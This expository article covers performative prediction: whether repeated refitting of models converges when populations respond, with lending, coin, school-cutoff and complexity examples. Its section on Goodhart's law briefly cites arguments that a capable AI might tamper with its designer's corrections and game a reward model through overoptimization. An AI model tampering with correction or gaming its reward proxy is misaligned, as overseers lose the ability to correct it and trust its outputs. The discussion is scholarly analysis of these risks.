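# Does repeated refitting converge when the population responds? Performative prediction, strategic response and capable optimizers

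## How the refitting loop works and what counts as success

Refitting, or retraining, means fitting a predictive model to recent data, using it, and fitting it again when new data arrive. Organisations do this routinely because the world changes and old models become less accurate. Sometimes the model's own predictions cause the change. A navigation app predicts that a road will be fastest, drivers crowd onto it, and the prediction fails. A video site puts the clips it expects a visitor to watch at the top of the page, and the visitor watches them. Each new model then learns from data that its predecessor helped to produce. Performative prediction, a young branch of machine learning theory, studies whether such a sequence of models settles, and whether it settles on a good one.

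Suppose a bank fits a model to records of past borrowers to estimate, from an applicant's financial history, how likely the applicant is to default. In those records, people with many open credit lines defaulted more often. The model therefore puts weight on open lines, the bank turns away applicants who have many of them, and applicants learn to close a few before they apply. Closing them changes their files but not their chance of repaying, so the old weights no longer fit the new files. The bank refits the model and gets different weights, and the next applicants adjust to those.

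*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, simulated a bank of this kind. The simulation started from 18,357 real borrower records with ten features each and let applicants alter three of them: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. Every applicant shifted each of these features against the weight that the current model gave it, and a constant ε set how far. Default outcomes stayed as recorded. The bank's model stopped changing after a few refits when ε was small, but swung back and forth without settling when ε was large. Because the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants respond, the result is evidence about the loop and provides very little evidence about how actual applicants behave.

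A lending model can also change who defaults. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that applicants with a high predicted risk may have to pay higher interest, which makes default more likely. The bank could in principle handle this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. They regard applicants' strategic changes to their files as the harder problem, because those changes undo the correlations the model learned from.

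### Stable models and optimal models

Call the model's parameters θ (for the bank, its list of weights), and write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, the penalty for the error that model θ makes on a data point z. Textbook statistics assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces it with a *distribution map* D(θ): the rule that gives the distribution of data arising when the model with parameters θ is in use. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is then the average loss of model θ on data that some model φ has produced, and one round of refitting is

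θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(t))).

The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Success can mean two things. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data from θ_S better, meaning that θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ. Refitting on those data returns the same model. A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if it minimises the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), over all θ. Here θ appears in both places because each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. The optimum can never have a higher performative risk than a stable model.

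The bank can easily check stability by collecting data under its current model, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. To certify that a model is optimal, it would have to know how applicants would respond to every model it has not tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, compare stable models to echo chambers. The data the bank sees under a stable model give it no reason to change that model, though a better one may exist. In game theory, the optimum is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best move for a player who goes first and knows how the other side will respond. A bank that merely refits takes each batch of data as given and does not anticipate how applicants will respond to the new model.

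The basic framework also assumes that the population has no memory, so deploying the same model in two different years produces the same distribution, whatever happened in between. This assumption is convenient but false for some responders.

### A loop with one number

The simplest case has a model that consists of a single number θ, the same prediction for everybody, with squared error as the loss. Let the average of the data be a + bθ when the prediction is θ. So a is the average that would arise under a prediction of zero, and b is how far the average moves for each unit of prediction. Under squared loss the best single prediction is the mean, so a refit gives

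θ(t+1) = a + bθ(t).

Set a = 1 and start from θ = 0. The table follows two populations through five refits.

| Refits so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |
| b = −1.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 | 3.4375 |

In the upper row the predictions close in on 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. In the lower row there is a stable prediction as well, 0.4, but the sequence jumps from one side of it to the other and lands further away each time. The algebra is short. If b is not 1, the stable prediction is θ* = a/(1 − b), and subtracting it from both sides of the recursion gives

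θ(t) − θ* = bᵗ (θ(0) − θ*).

Each refit multiplies the remaining gap by b, so the gap shrinks to zero when b is strictly between −1 and 1. At b = −1, the predictions alternate forever between two values. At b = 1 (with a = 1), no prediction is stable, because the data always average one more than the model predicted.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that the same recursion governs much richer models. In one setting, the model gives each item its own prediction, and the item's average outcome is a fixed part plus b times that prediction. Plain least-squares refitting converges from every starting point if and only if |b| is below 1. One of his examples is watch time on a video platform, where the fixed part might be the video's quality and the rest comes from the platform promoting videos it predicts people will watch. A more general theorem on mild responses rests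 on the same idea.

If the variance of the data does not depend on θ, the stable prediction in this example is also the optimal one. The performative risk is the variance plus (a + bθ − θ)², and the squared term is zero at θ*. So with b = −1.5 the optimal prediction is 0.4, but refitting from any other starting value moves away from it.

### A coin that listens to the forecast

Stable and optimal models can differ when the model influences how predictable the data are. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The term μX is the real dependence on the feature, and εθX is the effect of the forecast itself. The model predicts ½ + θX, again with squared loss.

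If the current model is θ(t), the best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ(t), which is the one-number recursion with a = μ and b = ε. Its fixed point is θ_S = μ/(1 − ε). For the optimum, split the performative risk into the variance of the coin, ¼ − (μ + εθ)², and the squared gap between the true and the predicted probability, (μ + εθ − θ)². They add up to

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2 the stable model is 0.25 and the optimal one about 0.333. Their performative risks are 0.1875 and 0.1833.

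When X = +1, the stable model correctly predicts heads with probability 75%. The optimal model predicts 83.3% when the true probability is 76.7%, but it has a smaller loss because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by fitting the data *learning* and lowering it by changing the data *steering*. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one increases the loss on the stable model's data by 0.0069, but the resulting shift in the data lowers the loss by 0.0111.

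If a forecaster deploys the optimal model and keeps refitting, the best fit to the data it produces is θ = 0.267. On that data, the new model looks like an improvement, with a loss of 0.1789 against the optimal model's 0.1833. Once it is deployed, however, the coin responds to it and the loss is 0.1860. Further refits bring θ down to 0.25. The difference in this example is only about 2%, but at no point could the forecaster have seen from the data that refitting was making things worse.

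### Goodhart's law, and a dispute about correction

Goodhart's law is the best-known warning about measures that people act on. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The bank's count of open credit lines is an example. Performative prediction is broader, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, because it also includes cases like the jammed road, where nobody was trying to fool the navigation app.

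The law does not cover what happens when somebody keeps correcting the measure, and people disagree about it. Some hold that a measure corrected often enough need not fail, even under optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this view mathematically with a designer who can put only some of the things she cares about into a machine's objective. Under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed list of those things eventually leaves her worse off without limit. She can gain instead if she may revise the list at regular intervals, provided the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with her revisions, and does not interfere with them. Others doubt that a strong optimizer would meet those provisos. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the problem returns each time a patch is tried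 and the machine's options widen again, and that a sufficiently capable machine might tamper with the correction itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a fixed objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to cause catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. They suggest continual updating as a possible remedy but leave the question of whether it would work to future research.

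The dispute arises in practice when developers train language models. Developers want helpful and accurate answers, but having people check every answer is slow and expensive. So they collect human judgements on a sample of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes these predictions as a proxy objective, a cheap stand-in for the real one. Developers then train the language model, called the *policy*, to score highly on this proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that pushing the score too far can make the answers worse by the standard the reward model was meant to track. They kept the reward model fixed while training the policy against it.

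Developers can also collect new judgements on the trained policy's answers, refit the reward model, and train the policy again. As *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) sets out, the reward model takes the place of the bank's refitted model, and the policy, which responds to it, takes the place of the applicants. A reward model is stable if it stays unchanged when refitted on people's judgements of a policy trained against it. The important difference is one of degree, because applicants make small changes, such as closing a credit line or two, whereas training searches for whatever raises the score.

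### Three separate questions

Whether refitting "works" can mean three things. The first is whether a fixed point exists, meaning a forecast that comes true after it is published. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that one can exist, contrary to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that a published economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself because people act on it. If the outcome and the forecast both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then a plot of outcome against forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. The argument requires continuity, which a lender or a school can break by acting on a cut-off score. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative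 Prediction*, stress that in general a single stable model need not exist.

Another question is whether refitting reaches a stable model. The population with b = −1.5 has a stable prediction, but refitting never finds it unless it starts there. There can also be several stable models, in which case the starting point may determine where the loop ends. Each refit along the way is also deployed, so real applicants are subject to a model that does not yet fit them.

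The last question is whether the model that refitting settles on is any good, which depends on whose standard one applies. Performative risk is the forecaster's own standard, and the coin example shows that a stable model can do poorly even on this measure. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always achievable, however the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a bank charges borrowers it considers risky so much that they default, its prediction was correct. Some American school districts estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can help those at risk, and they want their predictions of failure to turn out wrong.

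## The view that refitting converges when the response is mild

Perdomo and colleagues argue that repeated refitting can converge by itself. A new model changes how the population behaves, and the changed behaviour calls for another new model. If each change is smaller than the one before, the model and the behaviour both settle. They therefore describe refitting as a "natural equilibrating dynamic". The bank only has to keep refitting, and does not need to know how applicants respond, or even that they respond at all.

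The argument rests on a theorem in which "mild" means precisely that the response is weak compared with the curvature of the loss.

### Three constants and a ratio

The theorem uses the *earth mover's distance* to measure how far the data move. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least average distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. A distribution map has *sensitivity* ε if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between the models θ and θ′. If every applicant shifts a feature by 0.1 when the bank changes a weight by 1, then ε is 0.1. The limit must hold for every pair of models, so it rules out a population whose data jump when the model barely changes.

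The other two constants describe the loss. Its gradient gives the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and how steeply the loss rises in that direction. The loss has *smoothness* β if the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data point. It has *strong convexity* γ if it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction.

Write G(θ) for the model that the bank gets by refitting on data from θ. Together the constants form the *feedback ratio* ρ = εβ/γ, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two models

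‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θ_S, and refitting approaches it at a geometric rate from any starting point:

‖θ(t) − θ_S‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖θ(0) − θ_S‖.

The ratio does not depend on the choice of units. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that doubling the parameter scale halves ε, halves the effect of the data on the gradient and divides γ by four, so ρ is unchanged. The bank has some control over β and γ because it chooses the loss, but it has no such control over ε, which measures how strongly the applicants respond.

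### Why the models draw together

Two hypothetical banks have identical pools of applicants. One deploys θ, the other θ′, and then both refit. The proof tracks how the difference between their models changes over one round.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two banks' data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.

2. Take the second bank's new model, G(θ′), and compute its average gradient on each bank's data. Moving a record by a distance r changes its gradient by at most βr. The two averages therefore differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

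3. On the second bank's data the average gradient at G(θ′) is zero, because that model is the best fit there. On the first bank's data it is then at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖ long. The best fit to the first bank's data is G(θ), and curvature of at least γ means that the gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit. So γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the result.

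(If the best fit lies on the edge of the permitted range, its gradient need not be zero. But no permitted move lowers the loss, and the same inequality follows.)

If the "second bank" is the first bank one round earlier, each refit changes the model by at most ρ times as much as the previous refit did. When ρ is below 1, these changes add up to a finite total, so the sequence has a limit. Refitting leaves that limit unchanged, so the theorem proves that a stable model exists without having to assume it. There cannot be two stable models, because a refit would leave both unchanged but must also bring them closer together.

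In the one-number example with squared loss, β and γ are equal and ε is |b|, so ρ is also |b|. The gap in this example shrinks by exactly that factor.

Convergence can still be slow. The number of refits that guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the distance to the stable model is the smallest t for which ρᵗ is at most 0.01:

| Feedback ratio ρ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refits needed | 7 | 44 | 459 |

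A navigation app that refits every night completes 44 rounds in a month and a half. A bank has to wait for applicants to learn how the new model works and then to see whether they repay their loans, which Kehrenberg and colleagues note can take years. At one refit a year, the 44 rounds needed when ρ = 0.9 would take 44 years, and few populations would keep the same distribution map for that long. Kehrenberg and colleagues suspect that plain refitting is practical mainly where a simulator can stand in for the population.

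### Why weak sensitivity is not enough

Even a tiny response can keep refitting from converging, as a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues shows. The model θ is a number between −1 and 1, the outcome y always equals εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which is smooth and convex but linear in θ.

Suppose the deployed model is positive. Then y is positive too, the line slopes upwards, and the best fit is at the far left, θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the line slopes downwards and the best fit is now θ = 1. The models then alternate between −1 and 1 forever. A stable model exists at θ = 0, but refitting never reaches it. The outcome only moves between −ε and ε, yet the models would swing just as far if ε were one in a million, because without curvature even the slightest slope puts the best fit at one end of the range.

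When the data are fixed, strong convexity mostly makes the search for the best model faster. Here convergence can depend on it.

A common remedy is to add a penalty on large parameters. With an extra term (α/2)θ² in the loss, the best fit in the counterexample becomes −(εβ/α)θ as long as that value lies within the allowed range, and the models converge to zero whenever α is larger than εβ. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, a penalty weight of 0.02 is enough to halve the distance to zero at every refit. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is smooth and convex, the range of models is bounded and ε is below 1, a suitable penalty makes refitting converge to a model whose performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most an amount proportional to √ε/(1 − ε). The drawback is that the penalty pulls the bank's model towards a value the bank picked in advance.

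The smoothness of the loss also matters. In another of the paper's examples, the loss is strongly convex but has a kink, and refitting alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). Weakening the response widens the swings, and at ε = 0.01 they run from 2 to −50.

The remaining condition is that ρ is below 1. When ρ is 1 or more, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and refitting fails to converge for some populations, such as the one-number population with b = −1.5.

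### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Convergence would be worth little if the stable model were a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θ_S and every optimal model θ_O satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Here L is the most that the loss on a data point can change per unit the point moves. The bound does not involve the smoothness β, and it holds even where refitting fails to converge.

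The proof compares two effects of moving from the stable model to the optimal one, a distance d away. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so by strong convexity the move raises the loss on those data by at least γd²/2. The move also shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the decrease must be at least as large as the increase. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

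In the biased coin example from the introduction, with μ = ε = 0.2, the models are 0.083 apart, γ is 2, and L is 2/3 at the optimal model. The bound is 0.133, so it is loose here but of the right order of magnitude.

Closeness in parameters also limits the difference in performative risk. If the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the parameters, the stable model's risk exceeds the optimum's by at most 2Lε(K + Lε)/γ. If the response is mild enough, a bank that simply refits therefore ends up near the model it would have chosen had it known exactly how applicants respond. But when Lε/γ is large, the bound does not rule out stable models that are the worst choice available.

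### The lending simulation

The simulated bank described earlier was the first test of the theorem. Perdomo and colleagues took their records from *Give Me Some Credit*, a public Kaggle dataset, and picked them so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. The bank fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights that made the loss strongly convex.

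They modelled each applicant as someone who wants a low predicted risk but finds it costly to alter the file. Altering features x to x′ costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so small changes are cheap and large ones quickly become expensive. Weighing this cost against a predicted score that is linear in the features gives the best response

x′ = x − εθ

for the three alterable features. The sensitivity of the population is therefore at most ε.

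The convergence and failure described earlier came from trials at ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. In a reduced version with only two features, both alterable, repeated refitting converged at ε = 25 to a stable model close to the optimal one, but at ε = 100 the models oscillated.

Only the smallest of the four values, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. At that value, an applicant facing a weight of 1 shifts the feature by one hundredth of a standard deviation, a very small response. But refitting also converged far outside the condition. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reused the simulator with ε = 100 and found the stable model by refitting until it converged. They put γ/β at about 0.01, so ρ was around 10,000.

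A likely reason for the gap is that the constants describe the worst case. The proof uses only the curvature that every record is guaranteed to have, which in this simulation comes from the penalty alone. The logistic loss also has considerable curvature when averaged over thousands of varied borrowers. So a ρ above 1 is weak evidence that refitting will fail in a particular case.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population's distribution changes from one deployed model to the next. They note that most experiments in the field attach an invented response to real records, as this one did. So ε, the theorem's central quantity, has no measured value for lending or any similar case.

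### Deploying after every record, or waiting

The theorem assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution at every refit. The founding paper extended the result to finite samples, but it required ρ below one half, and the sample sizes in its guarantee grow exponentially with the number of entries in a record. With ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the sample size by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

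Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this obstacle with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training large models. The bank takes one record, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. It then has to decide whether to deploy the updated model, because only deployment changes how applicants behave. *Greedy deployment* releases the new model after every record. *Lazy deployment* makes many updates on data collected under one deployed model before releasing the next.

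Their running example is a service that forecasts travel time on one route. If it forecasts a slow trip, some drivers stay away and the trip is quicker than it would have been. Suppose rain would add ten minutes if nobody saw a forecast, and every minute of forecast delay removes a quarter of a minute of actual delay. The stable forecast then adds eight minutes for rain, since 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8, and is also optimal. A greedy service would update and release its forecast after each day's trip, while a lazy one would watch several days of traffic before releasing a new forecast.

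Both methods reach the stable model when ρ is below 1, given a standard limit on gradient noise. Under greedy deployment, the average squared error after k records falls in proportion to 1/k, as in ordinary training on fixed data. The population's response changes the constant in this rate by replacing the curvature γ with γ − εβ, which equals γ(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, this effective curvature approaches zero and convergence becomes very slow.

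Lazy deployment approximates full refitting. After the k-th release, the bank collects a number of records proportional to kᵅ before the next one, where α is a positive exponent it chooses. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 records and 10,000 releases to reduce the squared error to 0.0001. Lazy deployment needs about a million records but only 100 releases with α = 2, and about 100,000 records and 10 releases with α = 4. It is therefore a good choice when data are plentiful and each new model forces people to adapt.

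In experiments, greedy deployment did better when the response was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. This was true both in an artificial problem, estimating an average that moves with the published estimate, and in the credit simulator. In the simulator, greedy did better at ε = 0.001, which is within the range where convergence is guaranteed. Lazy did far better at ε = 100, and it improved further as the waits between deployments grew.

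### When people respond to predictions

Applicants rarely know the weights of a bank's model. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that institutions mostly keep their models private, and people see only the predictions or their consequences. The original definition of sensitivity does not reflect this, because it allows the population to respond differently to two neural networks that have very different parameters but give every applicant the same score. Neural networks also violate the theorem's other main condition, because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

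Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, address both problems by measuring everything in terms of predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever kind of model produces it. Their sensitivity condition limits how far the data can move when predictions change, and they measure the movement with the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squared relative change in how common each kind of record is. They also assume that no deployment makes any kind of applicant much rarer than in the original population, by more than a factor C. (Their actual condition is slightly weaker.) The feedback ratio is then

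√(Cε) · M/γ,

where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction and γ is now the curvature in the prediction. If this number is below 1 and any blend of two available models is also available, refitting converges to a single set of predictions. Neural networks do not satisfy the blending condition. For them, with squared error, the ratio doubles, and refitting reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions whose size depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal fit.

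The new measure is much stricter than the old one. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if a response produces kinds of records that did not occur before. In the original credit simulation every applicant moves to a new point, so that simulation would fail the condition at every ε. But the earth mover's version of the condition does not guarantee convergence. Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case in which it holds with any ε, however small, and refitting still alternates between two models. In their example a steep model turns a tiny shift in an applicant's features into a large change in the prediction.

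They tested the theory on the same Kaggle credit data with a small neural network and a different response. The simulated bank rejects an applicant with probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant replaces their alterable features with those of another random applicant. Predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ. The ratio for a neural network is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ exceeds about 0.67. Refitting converged when δ was 0.7 and when it was 0.9, as the theory predicts.

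At δ = 0.9, however, the bank rejects at least nine in ten applicants whatever the network predicts, so the predictions affect only the remaining tenth. The guarantee holds because the model has little effect on who changes their file. The result shows that refitting can converge without convexity in the parameters, which the original theorem could not show, but the experiment does not test a network whose predictions have much effect.

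### Faster convergence from older data

No better proof could guarantee that plain refitting converges for larger ρ or in fewer rounds. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that, in the original framework, refitting on some populations converges no faster than by a factor of ρ per round. They also improve the prediction-based result by comparing predictions on the data that the deployed model produces instead of on the original population. This removes C from the ratio, leaving √ε · M/γ, and they show that this rate is also the best possible under its assumptions.

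Going further requires a different procedure from plain refitting, which uses only the latest batch of data. Khorsandi and colleagues study what happens when the bank also keeps some older batches. Fitting to an equal mixture of the last two batches multiplies their bound on the ratio by √3/2, or about 0.87. If deployments change the mix of applicants only slightly (C close to 1), convergence is guaranteed for ratios up to about 1.155, including some at which plain refitting can fail.

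The one-number example shows why a mixture helps. With a = 1 and b = −1.5, plain refitting swung ever further from the stable prediction of 0.4. If each refit uses the average of the last two batches, the rule becomes

θ(t+1) = 1 − 1.5 × (θ(t) + θ(t−1))/2,

and after a first ordinary refit the predictions run 0, 1, 0.25, 0.06, 0.77, 0.38, 0.14, 0.61. They still overshoot, but the swings now shrink by about 13% a round on average, and the sequence converges to 0.4. The older batch comes from the opposite side of the stable point and cancels part of the error. If b were +1.5, both batches would lie on the same side, and the predictions would run away as before. Mixing therefore damps a response that overcorrects and does nothing for one that feeds on itself.

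In the credit simulation with swapped features, Khorsandi and colleagues compared fitting to the latest batch alone with fitting to the last two batches, the last four, the more recent half, and all batches so far. They measured how much the loss changed when the population responded to each new model, a change that disappears at a stable point. Using two batches instead of one cut this change by nearly half, most clearly in the early rounds, and an advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows reduced the change further, but by smaller and smaller amounts, while the time and memory per refit grew in proportion to the window.

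In the original framework, Khorsandi and colleagues construct a population for which every weighting of past batches leaves at least a fraction ρ/2 of the error after each round. At ρ = 0.9, reducing the error a hundredfold would take at least about six rounds, whereas plain refitting is guaranteed to do it in 44. No one has yet found a weighting that comes close to six rounds in general.

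## The view that strong responses defeat refitting

On the pessimistic view, some populations have no stable model, and others have one that no procedure could find in a reasonable time. This is a stronger objection than the fact that refitting can fail once ρ reaches 1, because a better procedure might succeed where refitting fails.

### A forecast that always defeats itself

Suppose a school helps a pupil whenever the forecast probability of dropping out is above one half. Suppose also that the help always works and that pupils without it always drop out. If the forecast is 1, the school helps, the pupil graduates, and the refitted model forecasts 0. The school then stops helping, the next pupil drops out, and the forecast returns to 1.

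The mathematics behind this story comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. In Farina and Perdomo's version, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is 0 if θ exceeds ½ and 1 otherwise. Refitting makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No forecast is stable, because the best forecast for either outcome produces the other. Each forecast in the sequence has a loss of 1, the largest possible. A constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of ¼, the smallest possible.

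The existence argument from 1954 fails here because the plot of outcome against forecast is discontinuous. It drops from 1 to 0 at ½, so it never meets the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. No finite sensitivity ε describes such a population. The direction of the jump also matters, because if a forecast above ½ brought about the outcome it predicted, the plot would jump upwards, and 0 and 1 would both be stable.

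### Cutoffs in Wisconsin's schools

Farina and Perdomo argue that jumps are common in practice because institutions turn a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision. A pupil just below a cutoff gets help that a pupil just above it does not. They cite evidence from Wisconsin, where the education department scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of graduating from high school on time. It labeled pupils "high risk" if their score plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785.

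*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared pupils just on either side of the risk cutoffs, who were nearly alike except for their labels. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing that graduation is much more likely just below the cutoff, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

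A jump of 4.8 points could still prevent a stable forecast for some pupils. In a group with identical records, 73% might graduate under a moderate label and 77.8% under a high-risk one. A forecast of 73% is below the effective cutoff of about 75.5%, so the group gets the high-risk label and 77.8% graduate. The refitted model then forecasts 77.8%, the label changes to moderate, and the rate falls back to 73%. But the forecasts swing by only 4.8 points, and if scores are accurate, this happens only to groups whose graduation rate under a moderate label is between 70.7% and 75.5%.

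Even with a cutoff, a population's data can change gradually. If pupils' scores are spread out, a slight change to the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff. The threshold example is extreme because everyone gets the same forecast and crosses together.

Any oscillation in Wisconsin also had little time to appear. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes, so its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14. On that schedule, no eighth-grade model before 2018–19 used data from pupils who had received eighth-grade scores, and the system ended in 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

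### Stable models that are infeasible to find

When the population's response has no jumps, a stable model usually exists. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove this for any finite sensitivity, however large, if the loss is convex and continuous and the set of permitted models is closed and bounded. Their proof does not give a practical way to find the stable model.

A large class of such problems is called *PPAD*. It can be illustrated with a huge network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street in and at most one street out. A walker starts at a junction with no street in. The walk must end, because there are finitely many junctions and the walker can never return to one already visited. But it may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit. PPAD consists of the search problems that translate into finding an end of this kind. A problem is *PPAD-complete*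 if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it.

Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is PPAD-complete. If any PPAD-complete problem can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with its size, then so can this one. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but most theorists doubt that it can be done.

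Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete almost as soon as ρ passes 1. They allow for approximate answers. A model is stable to accuracy η if, judging by the slope of the loss at that model, no permitted change would reduce the loss on its own data by more than η. The problem is already PPAD-complete for populations with ρ at most

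1 + η/0.0147,

or about 1 + 68η. At an accuracy of 0.001, that means a ρ of about 1.07. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data are an affine function of the parameters, meaning a constant plus a linear term.

The proof hides a hard problem inside a population. Let the loss be ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, and let deploying θ produce a single data point, z = g(θ). The gradient is θ − z, so the best fit is z itself, and a refit simply applies g:

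θ(t+1) = g(θ(t)).

Here β and γ are both 1, and ρ is the most by which g can stretch the distance between two models. A stable model is a fixed point of g, a point that g leaves where it is. Now take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This g has the same fixed points as T. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then g stretches them by at most 1 + λL, so a small enough λ makes ρ arbitrarily close to 1. But g moves each model only λ times as far as T does, so a search must be 1/λ times more accurate to find a fixed point of T. This is why ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to η.

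Finding a fixed point can be hard even when the response is affine, because each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the task normally reduces to solving linear equations. The limits make it necessary to work out which parameters are 0, which are 1 and which are in between, and d parameters allow 3ᵈ combinations. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove hardness for other convex ranges, such as a ball, but only for exponentially fine accuracies.

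A second theorem requires no assumption about PPAD. Suppose a bank can learn about its applicants only by deploying a model and seeing what the refit would be. Then, for some populations with ρ slightly above 1, any method of choosing the next model to deploy, including plain refitting, needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds even for a fixed, coarse accuracy. If each extra parameter doubled the number of refits, a model with 30 parameters would need about a billion.

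### How close to 1 the difficulty begins

When ρ is exactly 1, plain refitting can alternate forever, but Anagnostides and colleagues note that every stable model lies on the side towards which a refit moves. The bank can therefore find a stable model by deploying one, seeing which way the refit moves, discarding the part of the range on the other side, and repeating with a model from the middle of what is left. The time this takes grows polynomially with the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy.

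With a single parameter, the procedure is bisection and works for any continuous response. In the one-number population with b = −1.5, deploying 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 in turn shows that the stable prediction lies between 0.375 and 0.5. With many parameters and ρ above 1, the direction of a refit no longer reliably shows which way the stable point lies.

Some guarantees still hold when ρ is slightly above 1. Ignoring constants, Anagnostides and colleagues can find a stable model to accuracy η just as efficiently if ρ is at most 1 + η⁴. At an accuracy of 0.1, ρ can be about 1.0001. A method that Diakonikolas published in 2025 works for ρ up to about 1 + η, but its running time grows polynomially with 1/η, not just with the number of digits of accuracy. Hardness begins at about 1 + 68η, so the boundary between feasible and infeasible is known up to a constant factor.

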